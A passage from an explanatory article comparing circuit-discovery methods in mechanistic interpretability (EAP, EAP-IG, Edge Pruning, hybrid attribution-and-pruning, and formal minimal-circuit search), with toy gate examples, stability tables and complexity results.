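where $u_w$ is the output of $w$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde u_w$ its output on the corrupted one. Because the input to $v$ is a sum, the same gradient serves for every edge into $v$, and two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole graph. The user keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

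EAP needs a metric such as the logit difference for $L$. KL divergence from the full model does not work because it is at its minimum when the model is intact, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

EAP's scores do not depend on the order of the edges. Edges with equal small effects get equal scores, so EAP keeps or prunes them together unless the cut-off falls among them. EAP also handles opposing effects better than ACDC, because the helper and the suppressor both have large absolute scores and neither score depends on whether the other edge has been pruned.

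EAP can miss redundant inputs. The toy OR gate outputs $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. In the clean run both inputs are 1, so the ReLU receives −1, the gradient is zero, and EAP misses both inputs. In the corrupted run both inputs are 0, and the gradient with respect to each is 1. For the AND gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, the gradients are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Adding the scores from both runs therefore finds all the inputs of both gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues made this change to EAP, and it improved completeness more than the corresponding changes to ACDC and Edge Pruning did. The modified EAP was also clearly more faithful than the original, while the modified ACDC was not clearly more faithful, as one would expect if ordinary EAP misses every input of some OR gates.

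A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. If both inputs of the toy gate rise evenly from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, for both OR and AND gates. Each input then gets half the full score, so EAP-IG finds it if the cut-off is below that score.

EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three tasks in Syed and colleagues' 2024 comparison, but later results do not give a consistent ranking. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAP-IG as the state of the art among methods that intervene on a model. On the token-copying task described above, however, ACDC's circuits performed far better than circuits of the same size from a similar gradient method.

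EAP still depends on arbitrary choices in the data. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, EAP selected different edges, and the circuits overlapped less as more edges were kept. The names do not affect what the task requires, so this instability is as much of a problem for EAP as dependence on head order is for ACDC.

### Learning all the masks together

Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats circuit discovery as an optimisation problem. It gives each edge a mask $z$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the clean and corrupted values:

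$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{w} \big[ z_{wv}\,u_w + (1 - z_{wv})\,\tilde u_w \big].$$

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to keep the output close to the full model's while bringing the share of deleted edges to a target. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1.

Edge Pruning's objective measures the combined effect of all deletions, so the method can account for many small effects that add up. It can also restore an edge whose mask fell early in training. However, it may miss redundant inputs. Keeping the second input of an OR gate does not change the output and counts against the target for deleted edges, so Edge Pruning tends to drop one of the two. In the toy transformer, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the masks' starting values determined which input survived. The objective also favours deleting a helper and a suppressor together if their effects nearly cancel, as ACDC does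 in one of the two orders.

Chen, Jin and colleagues measured how much Edge Pruning's circuits vary between random seeds. They used GPT-2 for both tasks below, so their docstring circuits can't be compared with those from the four-layer model.

| Task and objective | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Lowest IoU of two runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 498.5 | 226 | 787 | 34.0% | 96.95% |
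| IOI, right answer only | 319.8 | 35 | 644 | 6.4% | 98.65% |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 3,427.5 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 34.4% | 88.25% |
| Docstring, right answer only | 1,749.0 | 329 | 3,241 | 10.9% | 99.75% |

As on IOI, KL divergence gives more stable circuits on docstring, but these have almost twice as many edges and are less accurate.

The combined test also made Edge Pruning more consistent. For circuits of 5,000 edges on IOI, the average number of edges that differed between two circuits fell by 509.5, compared with 127 for ACDC. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a separate mask for each test and averaged the two, because the objectives can interfere if one mask is trained on both. However, this averaging reduces random variation whatever gates the model contains, so the OR inputs cannot explain all of the improvement.

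A search can look for alternative circuits directly instead of relying on different seeds to reveal them. The version of DiscoGP that penalises the reuse of edges minimises a weighted sum of four terms. The first two reward accuracy and a small circuit, the third penalises circuits whose removal leaves the model able to do the task, and the last penalises edges already in an earlier circuit. Over 20 IOI runs, the penalty reduced the number of edges common to all circuits from 20 to 11 and increased the number found in at least one from 6,560 to 7,382, while average accuracy stayed above 99.5%. Random starts alone had therefore produced most of the variety. Chen, Jin and colleagues note that Edge Pruning cannot use this penalty directly because of how it enforces its sparsity target.

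### Scoring first, pruning second

Hybrid methods use a fast score to discard most edges and a slower method to choose among the rest. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines EAP with Edge Pruning. It sets a very low cut-off for the EAP scores so that edges with weak individual effects survive, and uses the scores to set the masks' starting values. The table shows its results for IOI on GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges deleted.

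| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence (nats) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and comes close to it on every measure. It also keeps all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP alone loses at this circuit size. Gu and colleagues say these heads have low individual scores because they work together. By the gate argument, however, EAP should find inputs that are all required and miss those that can replace each other. The heads may instead score low because they partly overlap, or because the gradient estimates their effect poorly.

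Starting the masks from EAP scores could make the result depend less on the random seed, but Gu and colleagues do not report the overlap between repeated runs. They tested one task on one model and did not tune the cut-off. The cut-off matters most for perfectly redundant inputs, because their EAP scores can be zero and any cut-off above zero would then remove them. A hybrid that uses ACDC as its second step has the same weakness and remains order-dependent among the edges that pass the filter.

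### Why no cheap method finds the smallest circuit

Finding the smallest faithful circuit is hard for reasons unrelated to ACDC. Adolfi and colleagues study a simple version of the problem. Given a multi-layer perceptron, a single input and a number $u$, the task is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, or to report that none exists. They prove that this is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Many such problems are also hard to approximate, whether the goal is to come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, to come within a fixed factor of it, or to be right with high probability.

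These results concern the worst case, and they treat single neurons of a perceptron as components, not the edges of a transformer. Finding the smallest circuit in a trained model could be easier. But no method can be fast on every network and always find the smallest circuit, so ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning cannot guarantee that they will find it.

Weaker guarantees require fewer tests. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A binary search can find such a circuit. It lists the edges in some order, deletes the first half, and then deletes more if the circuit is still faithful or fewer if it isn't, until it finds an edge whose deletion makes the circuit unfaithful. For GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges, this takes about 15 tests. But the resulting circuit may contain many useless edges, and it depends on the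 order of the list as much as ACDC's circuit does.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this with a search that repeats its passes until removing any remaining component would break the circuit. The number of tests can then grow with the square of the number of components. Repeated passes would remove the leftover edges from a single ACDC run, but pairs of edges that could be removed together, like the helper and the suppressor, may remain.

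To rule out such pairs, the paper uses a stricter criterion for faithfulness. The circuit must match the model over a continuous range of inputs, whatever values the deleted components take within a range that includes those inputs. Any combination of values that the components could take separately must also count as possible. Under these conditions, adding a component to a faithful circuit cannot make it unfaithful, so a single greedy pass is enough, as in the simple case proved earlier.

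Deleting both the helper and the suppressor looks harmless when both carry corrupted values, because their effects cancel. The stricter criterion lets deleted edges take any possible value, so it also covers the case in which the helper is corrupted and the suppressor is clean. The loss in that case is 0.04 instead of 0.0025, so a cap of 0.02 prevents the search from deleting both. The search can still delete one input of an OR gate, and the order still determines which one.

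*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also describes a way to find redundant groups. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks the model even if everything else stays. The two inputs of a two-input OR gate form a blocking set together, but neither does alone. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. The algorithm tests single components first, then pairs, then groups of three, and computes the smallest set that contains a member of every blocking set found so far. If that set is a faithful circuit, no smaller one exists. Even if it isn't, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and some circuits found by a single greedy pass were exactly that size. The list of blocking sets is more useful for studying redundancy than the smallest circuit, which needs only one input of each OR gate.

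Proving that a circuit agrees with the full model over a whole input range is slow even for small networks. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, an ordinary greedy search that checked sampled inputs took 0.23 seconds and returned circuits averaging 16.5 components. Proving agreement over the whole range took about 50 minutes and gave circuits averaging 19.2 components. Only 46.5% of the ordinary circuits remained faithful over that range, compared with all of the proven ones. These circuits consist of image filters, and the networks are far smaller than GPT-2. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that proof-based methods in general still work only on small models.

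*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model instead of the search. After attempts to verify circuits found in trained transformers failed, it installs a symbolic program as the circuit's attention mechanism and adjusts only parameters that have no effect once the program is removed. A solver can then check whether the circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a specified set. The researchers don't have to choose among redundant edges because they know which part produces the behavior, but this method cannot show which edges the original model used.
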